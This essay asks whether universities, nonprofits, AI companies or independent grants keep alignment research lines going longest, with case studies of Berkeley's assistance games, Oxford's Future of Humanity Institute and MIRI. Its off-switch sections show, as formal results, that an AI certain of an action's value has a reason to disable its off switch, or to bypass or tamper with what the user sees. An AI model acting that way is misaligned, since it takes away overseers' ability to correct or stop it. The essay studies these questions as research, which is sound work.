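# Whether universities, nonprofits, AI companies or independent grants keep alignment research going longest

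## What counts as a research line lasting

Alignment research is the technical study of how to make AI systems act as people intend and how to notice when they do not. University groups, nonprofit institutes, AI companies and individuals on grants all do it. In each setting, some projects have run for years and others have stopped early. People deciding where to fund this work or take a job doing it would like to know which setting keeps a project going longest.

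How long a line of alignment research lasts matters because useful results tend to come late. A group might spend two years on a theory of how neural networks represent goals and stop before testing a single prediction. It may leave some definitions, notes and code that only the group can run, and a newcomer would have to start more or less from scratch. One more year might have produced a result that other people could use, even if the result were that the theory fails. Lasting longer is not a merit in itself, though. Some projects ought to stop because they have their answer, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that "activity is not the same as progress".

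A *research line*, or *agenda*, is a series of works on one problem or approach, each building on the last. A *team* is a named group inside one organisation. If the organisation dissolves the team, the line can continue elsewhere. A line's *home* is the kind of organisation that funds and houses the work.

Research lines do not correspond one-to-one with teams or homes. *Methodology*, the page explaining how the 2025 survey was compiled, describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans papers and organisations "in a messy many-to-many relation". An agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". At the coherent end is the work on circuits at the AI company Anthropic, which traces the small computations inside a network. At the other end is "iterative alignment", the everyday practice of training models to give better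 outputs, which has no leader and, by the survey's estimate, occupies more than 500 people. Closing one team would not end a line of that size, and it belongs to no single home. The question of which home keeps a line going longest therefore concerns the smaller lines, which have a few identifiable people and an identifiable funder.

### Who pays, for how long, and who can end the work

The *right to stop* is the power to end a line of work. The researcher, the employer or the funder may hold it, and universities, nonprofits, AI companies and independent grants differ largely in how they divide it among the three.

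A tenured professor has a salary with no end date and chooses which problems to work on, and neither a dean nor a foundation can easily order them to drop one. But doctoral students and postdocs do much of the work. They leave after a few years, and outside grants often pay for them and their computing time. One source of such grants in the 2024 survey is a joint programme of the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The programme granted $18 million in 2024 to academics and near-academics. If a funder withdraws, a university research line can shrink to the professor alone.

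A nonprofit institute pays its staff from donations and foundation grants, which typically cover a year or a few years at a time. Its leaders can stop a line of research without closing the institute by moving staff and money to different work, which is called a *pivot*. Funders also have some say, because they can decline to renew their support. Some groups are not legal entities and work under *fiscal sponsorship*, in which an existing charity receives and administers their money.

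Companies pay researchers from investment and revenue, so the work doesn't depend on grants, and the researchers may get access to models and computing power that few outsiders have. But the line lasts only as long as executives want it, and they can abandon a published plan. OpenAI announced Superalignment, a four-year alignment programme, in July 2023 and dropped it within a year (Laptop Mag, *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan*, 2024).

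An independent researcher applies to a fund for a stipend and works alone or with one or two others. The stipends can be short. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many such researchers, includes a six-month stipend to continue AI safety research among its fictionalised examples of borderline applications. During those six months nobody can tell the grantee to change subject, a freedom few employees have. The grantee then faces a *funding cliff*, a date on which the money ends with nothing arranged to replace it. The research can lose its funding without the funder cancelling anything, and the standard for renewal can change for reasons unrelated to the work. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects of its kind, and it estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have missed the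 new bar (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023).

Government institutes are a fifth home for alignment research. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes with public money, so ministers and legislatures can ultimately end their work. Some research lines have passed through these institutes when the people working on them took government jobs. According to the 2024 survey, the British institute had already survived a change of government.

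### Three measures of lasting

Lasting can mean that the team still exists, that new work still appears, or that later work builds on what came before. Team survival is the easiest to observe, since organisations announce teams and journalists report when they close. Output continues if at least one person from the original group still publishes on the same problem with a recognisably related approach. *Follow-on work*, research by people outside the original team that builds on its results, is the hardest to judge. A paper can cite another in a long list without using anything from it, so someone has to read the later work and check whether it uses a method, dataset, theorem or finding from the original.

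Team survival, continued output and follow-on work by others can give very different results for the same research line. In an invented example, a company forms a team of five in 2021 to study whether one AI model can catch another model's lies. They build a test set and publish three papers. In 2023 the company changes priorities and dissolves the team. Two of the five move to a university and publish two more papers using the same test set, the last in 2025. The effort lasted two years by team survival and at least four by continued output. But if nobody outside the original five has used the test set, there is no follow-on work, and the line will end when those two researchers lose interest.

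If the company instead kept the team, its name and its manager but assigned it to filter spam, the research line would have ended even though the team still existed. If all five researchers left research in 2023 but a group abroad took up the test set and kept extending it for a decade, the line would have continued without them or their employer.

A reader and a compiler of the 2024 survey used different measures of whether Superalignment had lasted. The reader was looking at the team, and the compiler at its research agenda. The survey had listed only the team's name as inactive. The reader asked whether the team itself hadn't dissolved, the compiler answered that other parts of the community were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed.

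The best measure depends on who is using it. An employee cares about whether the team lasts. For the field as a whole, follow-on work probably matters most, because it can continue after everyone who began the line has left. Follow-on work is slow to appear, so its absence after two years doesn't mean the line has failed.

### The annual agenda reviews

The main record of which research lines are still active is a series of annual surveys for 2023, 2024 and 2025, each with "shallow review" in the title. When the compilers began the series in 2023, they wrote that existing maps of the field were mostly too old to use, and that researchers had no common knowledge of what everyone was doing and why, what people had abandoned and why, or what they had merely renamed.

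The method has taken more work each year. For 2024 the compilers started from the previous year's list, searched conference papers and preprints, and collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, then read the hundred that scored highest on reader votes and novelty. They spent about an hour on each entry and admitted that their criterion for inclusion was "vibes". For Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) they spent about two hours per entry. They gathered every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 known researchers, for a total of some 3,300 candidate links. Language models sorted the links first, and people went through what remained by hand. Ten friends read the draft, and the compilers asked fifty specialists to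 quickly check the parts they knew.

Two lists at the end of the 2024 and 2025 reviews bear most directly on survival. One holds agendas and organisations with no public output that year, which the compilers describe in 2025 as otherwise active. The other, headed "Graveyard", holds those "known to be inactive", so an entry there means the compilers judged that the work had ended, not just that nothing was published. Before moving entries to either list in 2025, the compilers in most cases asked people involved whether they had missed something, which makes the Graveyard fairly trustworthy about what it includes. But its entries are mostly bare names with at most a short remark, so they don't resolve the half of the 2023 complaint about why people abandon lines.

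Absence from the reviews is much weaker evidence, as the compilers warn in *Methodology*. The 2024 review at first left out Steven Byrnes, who studies how human social instincts work and whether designers could build something like them into AI. A compiler restored the entry after Byrnes pointed out the omission in a comment. Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* (December 2026) describes work on the same main threat model as in 2019, so this line of research continued for at least two years after the review omitted it.

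Entries can also disappear because the compilers change the categories. In 2025 they replaced the top-level division between "control" and "understanding" with one between black-box methods, which rely only on a model's behaviour, and white-box methods, which use its internals. They also grouped work less by its leading personalities and more by type of solution, and they say the scheme is specific to that year. Growth in the lists is also an unreliable guide. The reviews went from about 200 links in 2023 to about 300 and then about 800, which the compilers attribute both to a more thorough search and to growth in the field. Not every entry is accurate, either. One reader found that a 2025 entry gave invented titles for three papers, though the links led to real work, and listed a critique that did not exist.

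A bigger problem for comparing homes is that the reviews miss different things in each. They rely on public information, so they miss unpublished company research. The compilers wrote in 2024 that academic work is often unindexed and hard to find. They also say they exclude exploratory research, meaning anything without a manifesto, and a lone grantee in the first months of a project is quite likely not to have one. The reviews are still the best record available and are good for confirming that a line was active in a particular year, but they are a poor basis for calculating how often lines end.

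### Why the homes are hard to compare

Even with a perfect record, the small number of lines would make comparison difficult. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten lines began in universities and ten in companies, and that after five years two of the university lines and four of the company lines had stopped. That difference could easily be chance. If lines were equally likely to stop in either setting, six stops among the twenty would split at least this unevenly about 63% of the time. To distinguish a true stopping rate of 20% from one of 40%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a researcher would need roughly 80 lines in each setting, and the whole 2025 review has about 70 agendas.

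Most of the lines are also young. The compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. If the number of lines has always grown at that rate, there were about 40% as many five years ago as now ($1/1.2^5$), so at most about 40% of today's lines can be more than five years old, even if none had ever stopped. At most about 16% can be more than ten years old.

Youth causes a particular statistical problem. A line that began in 2023 and is still active in 2026 has lived at least three years, and nobody knows how much longer it will go on. Statisticians call such a lifetime *censored*. Averaging only the lines that have ended would throw the censored ones away and make every home look worse than it is, especially a home whose lines began recently. The usual remedy goes year by year. Let $n_i$ be the number of lines that reached age $i$ and whose following year is on record, and $d_i$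 the number of those that stopped during that year. The estimated share of lines that reach age $t$ is then

$$S(t) = \prod_{i<t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

This method includes each active line for as long as it has been observed, but it cannot make up for a shortage of old lines. At high ages $n_i$ falls to a handful, so a single closure can change the estimate a lot.

Research lines that survived are also easier to see. The reviews began in 2023, so a line that ran from 2015 to 2019 could not appear in them as a live agenda, while one that started in 2015 and was still active could. This makes whichever homes hosted most of the early work look better at sustaining research than they were.

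Universities, nonprofits, companies and independent grants attract different kinds of work. A mathematician can pursue a theory for years on one salary, but experiments on the largest models need computing power and access that a company can withdraw. FAR AI, a nonprofit, aims for research that is too big for academia or independents but, in the 2024 compilers' words, "not totally aligned with the interests of the labs". If cheap theory lasts longer than expensive experiments wherever it is done, the settings with more theory will look more durable even if they do nothing to help research last. Comparing similar lines across settings would help, as would following one line as it moves between them, but both approaches leave even fewer cases to study.

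Finally, the homes share funders, so their failures are not independent. Open Philanthropy has funded nonprofit institutes and part of the academic programme with the National Science Foundation, and it supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. Some funding now also depends on the value of AI companies. Money comes from their employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that big individual donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash in the value of AI companies could therefore end research lines at companies, at nonprofits and among grantees within the same year, and a tally by home would count that one event as several separate failures.

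## The case for universities

Tenure lets a professor work on one problem for twenty years, even after it goes out of fashion. New doctoral students arrive every year, learn the problem from the professor and older students, and extend the work in their theses. A few become professors and start their own groups, so a line of research that began in one group can continue in several. Professors and students can all publish their findings, which lets people they have never met continue the work.

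Saurabh Bagchi, a professor of computer engineering at Purdue University, puts most weight on the freedom to publish. In Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, Bagchi argues that companies often forbid staff to look for flaws in the products that earn them money, while academics build their reputations by finding such flaws. Bagchi is writing about protecting AI systems from attackers, but the argument also applies to alignment, where an unwelcome finding may concern the employer's own model. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff checking papers closely for unflattering implications, and says this shaped which projects people were willing to take on. A list of research lines that ended would not include projects that nobody started for this reason.

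*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that academia is slow, bureaucratic and obsessed with credentials, but calls it "a powerful machine forcing researchers to make concrete advances". It argues that writing a paper makes a researcher state a definite problem and show a definite solution, and that universities have senior people who can train junior ones. The writer would like independent research to be the exception.

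A commenter on the post agreed that some people and projects belong in universities but doubted that a university would keep using alignment money for alignment. The commenter suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in AI safety, the university would spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing and put "AGI safety" in the press release. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.) Tenure protects a professor who drops an alignment problem as much as one who stays with it. It also doesn't stop professors from leaving, and the mathematician Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post.

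### Assistance games at Berkeley

The best example of long-running university research is the work on *assistance games* at the University of California, Berkeley. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine both want what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) set out the version that later work builds on. Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote it as a doctoral student with three professors, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley the same year, and Open Philanthropy granted it $5.6 million that August, according to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

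The paper starts from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine infers a person's goal from their behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is close to optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in this as a way of giving machines the right goals. The first is that a robot that adopts the goals it infers might watch someone make coffee every morning and end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal always to serve the person. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people behave as though no robot were there, but someone who knows that a robot is learning can often do better by teaching it.

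In the model, a person and a robot receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state of the world $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person values. Only the person observes $\theta$. In one example from the paper, the two make office supplies, and $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make only two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

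Suppose a person has $\theta = 0.52$, a very slight preference for paperclips, and a robot starts out thinking every value of $\theta$ equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. The robot would learn only that $\theta$ is above one half, guess about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, for a total value of $92 \times 0.52 \approx 47.8$. If the person instead makes one of each, a robot that expects to be taught can read this as near-indifference and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.04 in the first step and gains 3.2 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that expert demonstration is, in general, not part of the best joint strategy. They also proved that the robot needs to track only the current state and its own beliefs about $\theta$, which reduces the two-player problem to a planning problem for one agent, though still a hard one.

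Later in 2016 the same four people applied the model to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, considered a robot that has an action in mind whose value to the person, $U$, it does not know. It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can wait and let the person decide. A rational person lets the robot proceed only if $U$ is positive, so the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

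$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0) \ge 0.$$

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0, but waiting for the person to decide is worth 6, because the person will block the action if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, whereas earlier work had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off. The reason disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value $U$. If the robot is certain that the action is good and thinks the person makes mistakes, it has a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler a big red off switch.

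Solving these games took a lot of computation, because the robot had to consider every way in which the person's behaviour might depend on $\theta$. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor. They used the fact that the person has no uncertainty to simplify the Bellman update, the step in which a planning algorithm calculates the value of a situation from the values of those that might follow. The change also meant they no longer had to assume that the person is perfectly rational. Both first authors were new to this line of research, and their co-authors included Jaime Fernández Fisac, a Berkeley student.

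Then the first group of students left. CHAI (2020) announced that Fisac had become an assistant professor at Princeton, that Hadfield-Menell would go to MIT in 2021, and that Rohin Shah, who had argued for assistance games as a better way to train AI systems, would join DeepMind, Google's AI company. On a company team, losing three such people within about a year could easily have ended the work.

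It continued at Berkeley with new people and a harder question. The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows, which is least likely for the powerful systems that make shutdown a worry in the first place. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumption. In their main example an AI assistant has some code that will delete files for a user. The code works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. The user knows which version the computer has and the assistant knows which version the code suits, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

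| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best rule is to refuse on an old system, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on a new one, where it is +2. The overall average is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, which the user approves on a new system and refuses on an old one. So even an assistant that wants only what the user wants, working for a perfectly rational user, sometimes does best to bypass the user. Garber and colleagues also showed that obvious remedies can backfire. In some games, the assistant defers less often when the user is given more information or the assistant is given less. They connect this to the setting of *Observation Interference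 in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), in which an assistant can have reason to tamper with what the user sees.

The earlier work was either theoretical or tested in small grid worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without having seen the plan, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. A standard learning algorithm barely helped, because it had to learn to guess the plan and act on the guess at the same time, from very noisy rewards. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks: a neural network predicts the player's actions and the rewards, and a search over possible moves uses those predictions. A simulated player working alone completed about 71% of a new house in 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the player completed 80% in 158 actions,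 compared with 74% in 191 actions with the best version of the standard algorithm. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

At Berkeley, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. A person and an AI assistant play $T$ rounds, and the person's preferences may change between rounds. The methods guarantee the pair a total reward of at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists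 believe to be different are the same.

At Princeton, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of assistance games that a robot can solve exactly after a single exchange. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The next block must go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second. When the person places it at the side, a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that this move was certain under the first goal and had a one-in-two chance under the second, so its belief in the first goal rises from $b$ to $2b/(1+b)$. Starting from $b = 0.2$, that is only one third, so the robot builds the second shape whatever the person does. A robot that expects the person to teach it infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have placed the block on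 top. It therefore treats the side block as a clear request for the first shape and builds that.

Research on assistance games has therefore lasted ten years by every measure used so far. The centre still exists, and it invited about 250 people to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). New results keep coming, including one from a former student's group. Russell is an author of at least six of the Berkeley papers, published from 2016 to 2026, and those papers have five different first authors. This pattern fits the argument about cohorts, in which the professor stays with the question while the students change.

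Not all graduates keep working on assistance games, though Fisac did. Stephen Casper, whom Hadfield-Menell supervises at MIT, previously worked at CHAI, but the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* page describes Casper's subjects as interpretability, robustness and auditing. Those are alignment research too, and Casper's training at CHAI may well have helped.

The value of ten years of work on assistance games is also open to question. AI companies have mostly passed over the approach and train their assistants mainly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games would do better, because the assistant would aim at what the person wants and so gain nothing by fooling the rater, but they admit that the approach remains poorly studied. *Corrigibility Transformation*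 (2025) makes the more basic criticism that the off-switch result applies to an AI that is already trying to serve a human's interests, which nobody knows how to build reliably. Later papers still use the framework. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) starts from the framework's account of uncertainty about human goals. Tenure has kept the approach alive, but whether that was a good use of resources depends on whether the approach turns out to be right.

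### Papers, theses and long problems

Doctoral students lack a professor's freedom because they have to finish a thesis on time and need papers to get their next job. A critic commenting on *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that this pushes researchers towards whatever they can do with current systems and towards subproblems they can solve quickly, leaving the core difficulty untouched. The post's writer accepted that some of this would happen but thought it better than the existing situation, in which the field could hardly measure its progress. The writer added that breakthroughs come to people who understand a problem in detail. Another commenter doubted that anyone could divide alignment into useful subproblems so early, and suspected that whoever managed it would already have solved the hardest part.

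Research on assistance games offers evidence both for and against universities. Nine years passed between the first Berkeley paper and a method that worked with a realistic number of goals. A team of engineers under one manager would probably have got there sooner, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to design their Minecraft task so that an academic group could afford to train in it. But the later papers built on the first. The 2018 paper removed a computational obstacle described in the 2016 paper, and the 2024 paper removed an assumption noted in a footnote to the 2016 paper. This series of short projects lasted because someone in a permanent position remembered what the next one should be.

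Some researchers complain that universities are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Machine learning researchers largely avoid this delay by posting papers online before review. The delay gives someone who expects human-level AI within two years a reason to work elsewhere, but it doesn't make a line of research more likely to stop.

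Deadlines do more damage in a group whose staff have no permanent posts and whose funding comes with conditions. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford began as such a group.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. It studied large questions about humanity's future, including the risk of extinction, and for some years had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. One of them, Anders Sandberg, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He recalls that staff felt strongly constrained to write papers other academics would recognise, and sometimes took on less relevant subjects just to pay the bills. The institute's first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

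AI became one of the institute's main subjects around 2011. It hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Meanwhile, the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. After the book's success, Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 gift was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff.

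In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent, partly because of the freeze and partly because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring.

The two sides explain the conflict differently. Former staff told the journalist Tom Ough that they thought the faculty wanted to restrict their work. They had a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the effort of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also reports that the institute had a reputation for being difficult. Its staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments, and once they failed to cancel a guest's SIM card, leaving the faculty with the bill. Seán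 Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The underlying disagreement was about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. The institute had also outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

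The freeze weakened the institute over several years. Its largest team, which studied the governance of AI, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led a programme for young researchers, resigned that August, writing that Bostrom delegated badly and had put personal research ahead of relations with the university. The resignation letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for an offensive 1996 email about race that a critic had found. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and concluded in August that Bostrom did not hold racist views and that the apology was sincere. Senior staff considered appointing a chief executive, moving to the physics faculty or a college, or leaving Oxford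 altogether, but none of these happened.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closure statement, the faculty decided late in 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university gave its lack of capacity to manage the institute as the reason and denied any connection with the email. Oxford's own statement says only that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research.

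Sandberg blames the institute for part of this. It put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, misjudged several times how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group too long after it had grown.

The final report also explains why tenure was no help. Because Oxford made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, the institute hired people on contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. That policy let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but it also let the faculty end the institute without dismissing anybody. The funder was willing to pay and the researchers wanted to stay, but the decision to close the institute belonged to the faculty, which had little stake in the work. A research institute inside a university has the university's name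 and rules, but unless its members hold permanent posts, it lacks the protection that makes universities attractive.

Some of the work continued without the institute. The governance team became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 the centre's most productive year of research. Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI. Jan Leike, who was at the institute early on, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback and now works at Anthropic.

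### When the professor or the students leave

An ordinary university group is safer from that kind of closure but depends heavily on one person. David Krueger led an alignment group at Cambridge and is now a professor at the University of Montreal. A professor who moves can restart the same research with new students, but the group left behind has a harder time. A student halfway through a doctorate has to move too, finish under a supervisor in another country, or find another supervisor in the department, which is difficult because few departments have two alignment professors.

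Companies also draw people away from universities. Transformer puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university can supply, and Krueger says many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. Krueger adds that access varies inside the companies, where some employees report having little more than academics do. Bagchi thinks the contrast is overstated, since academics can study and adapt the models that companies release openly, salaries in AI departments have risen, and many professors hold part-time posts in industry. But Bagchi also says that people with a company affiliation are often not free to discuss the weak spots in that company's products.

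CHAI's 2020 notice and CHAI (2021) give a small sample of where alumni go, naming seven people. Three became assistant professors (Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and Karthika Mohan, who went to Oregon State), three went to companies and one went on to a master's degree. The field as a whole can absorb losses to industry on that scale as long as new students keep arriving, and at present they do. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that "academia is not hurting for students". Such losses are more serious for a particular line of research, which may have only two or three students who understand it well enough to lead it.

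Money for students is another weak point. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, so the groups that do it turn to private donors. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes CHAI as supported by gifts from independent donors who share its aims. Those gifts probably shield CHAI from much of the direct effect of the cuts to US federal research grants since 2025, which are a much greater threat to groups that depend on National Science Foundation money. But the cuts make it harder for a donor-funded group to replace a donor who leaves.

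## The case for nonprofit institutes

An independent nonprofit institute depends on donations, as CHAI largely does, but it is a separate legal entity, so no university faculty can freeze its hiring, as one at Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute. Its researchers are staff, not students, so they don't have to leave just as they have learned the problem. They have no classes to teach or product to release, and the institute's leaders can choose each of them for their interest in a single goal.

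Nonprofit institutes matter most for research that takes a long time to produce useful results, or whose results nobody else wants. Suppose a researcher spends three years looking for the right definition of "agent" or "explanation" and ends up with two candidates and a list of reasons each fails. A doctoral student would struggle to turn that into a thesis, and a company with a model to release next spring has little use for it. An institute whose donors care about the goal can count it as progress and pay for a fourth year.

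### The plan for Resolution

Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, makes a recent and detailed version of this case. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, founded it with two colleagues from the institute and four people from the small nonprofit Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who gave up tenure. They brought with them existing research on debate between AI systems and on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn.

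Resolution's founders want reasons to trust a superintelligent system before anyone trains it. They think AI companies mostly react to failures, using methods that work but give little idea of when they will stop working. Resolution will look for principled reasons to expect an AI that behaves well in tests to behave well outside them. One such reason would be an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level given enough time and data. Nobody has such a proof for neural networks, and the founders don't aim for one. They plan to prove theorems under simplifying assumptions, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as they can. They know of no approach that is very likely to succeed, so they intend to try many.

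Speed is another reason for wanting a large organisation. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get only six exchanges, while people in one building can talk every day. The founders also say that none of the existing theory nonprofits has yet changed how companies build their largest models. A big institute can spread the cost of the security that companies may demand before they share unreleased models, and the founders expect it to raise money more easily than several small ones. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years and $100–150 million initially, then at least ten times as much if the early research goes well. Much of the money would pay for AI systems to do research.

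Joining a company would have given them access to models and security at once. They stayed out partly because their research may find only obstacles, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also think that safety research inside companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental. A researcher promised freedom might still get drawn into urgent work before the next model release.

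Irving once thought that most technical safety research belonged in companies, which have the scale and the best models, and so expected to give it up for policy advice on leaving Google DeepMind for the British institute in 2023. "This was a bad take!" Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI*. Some work does go most smoothly in a company, such as experiments that need full access to a leading model's internals. By Irving's account, the mistake was to treat that work as the important part, a habit encouraged by "AI lab blinders" and some groupthink.

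Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, so his testimony is informed, though he is about to start a nonprofit himself. It is also more about which research gets started than how long it lasts. Resolution's planned structure is more relevant to how long research lasts. A handful of research directors will have "substantial autonomy" over the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas, and they will report to Irving. This is weaker protection than tenure, because directors who are free to choose what to study could still lose their budget the next year. An organisation that runs many research bets also always has a reason to move money away from those that look unpromising. The founders list the pull towards urgent work as a danger inside Resolution.

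Resolution could also cut research short elsewhere. It will recruit from the same small pool of experienced people that other nonprofits need, and it does not plan at first to train researchers who need much supervision. The founders admit both problems. They say they will urge funders to support smaller groups and may later pass on some of their own money.

### Agent foundations at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no students or product, and its donors shared its aims. Even so, its leaders parted ways in 2024 with the team behind its best-known research.

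That team worked on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. It covers how a machine could predict a world that contains the machine itself, what it means for a machine to have a goal, and whether the machine would keep that goal after rewriting its own code. MIRI made this its main work in 2013 because it believed engineers could hardly build a trustworthy AI if nobody could describe one on paper.

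One early result, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published in 2013, concerns an AI that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of mathematics $T$, that the action is safe. The AI is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future decisions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Write $P$ for "this action is safe" and $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". The AI must then prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every possible action. But a theorem of the logician Martin Löb says that

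$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

An AI that could prove the guarantee for every action could prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones, so its proofs would be worthless. An AI that reasons in $T$ can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation has to reason in a weaker system than the last.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, a member of the team until that year, calls the search for a way round such problems the "tiling agents" programme. Demski describes the broader question as when one intelligence can trust another, which includes both an AI's trust in its successors and people's trust in an AI. Some of the team's later work replaced proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims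 not yet proved, and showed that its current estimates come to agree with its forecasts of its later ones.

Agent foundations research had already continued through one change of plan at MIRI. In 2017 the institute moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme, most of it unpublished, and kept the older work going on a smaller scale. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote in December 2020 that the newer programme had "largely failed".

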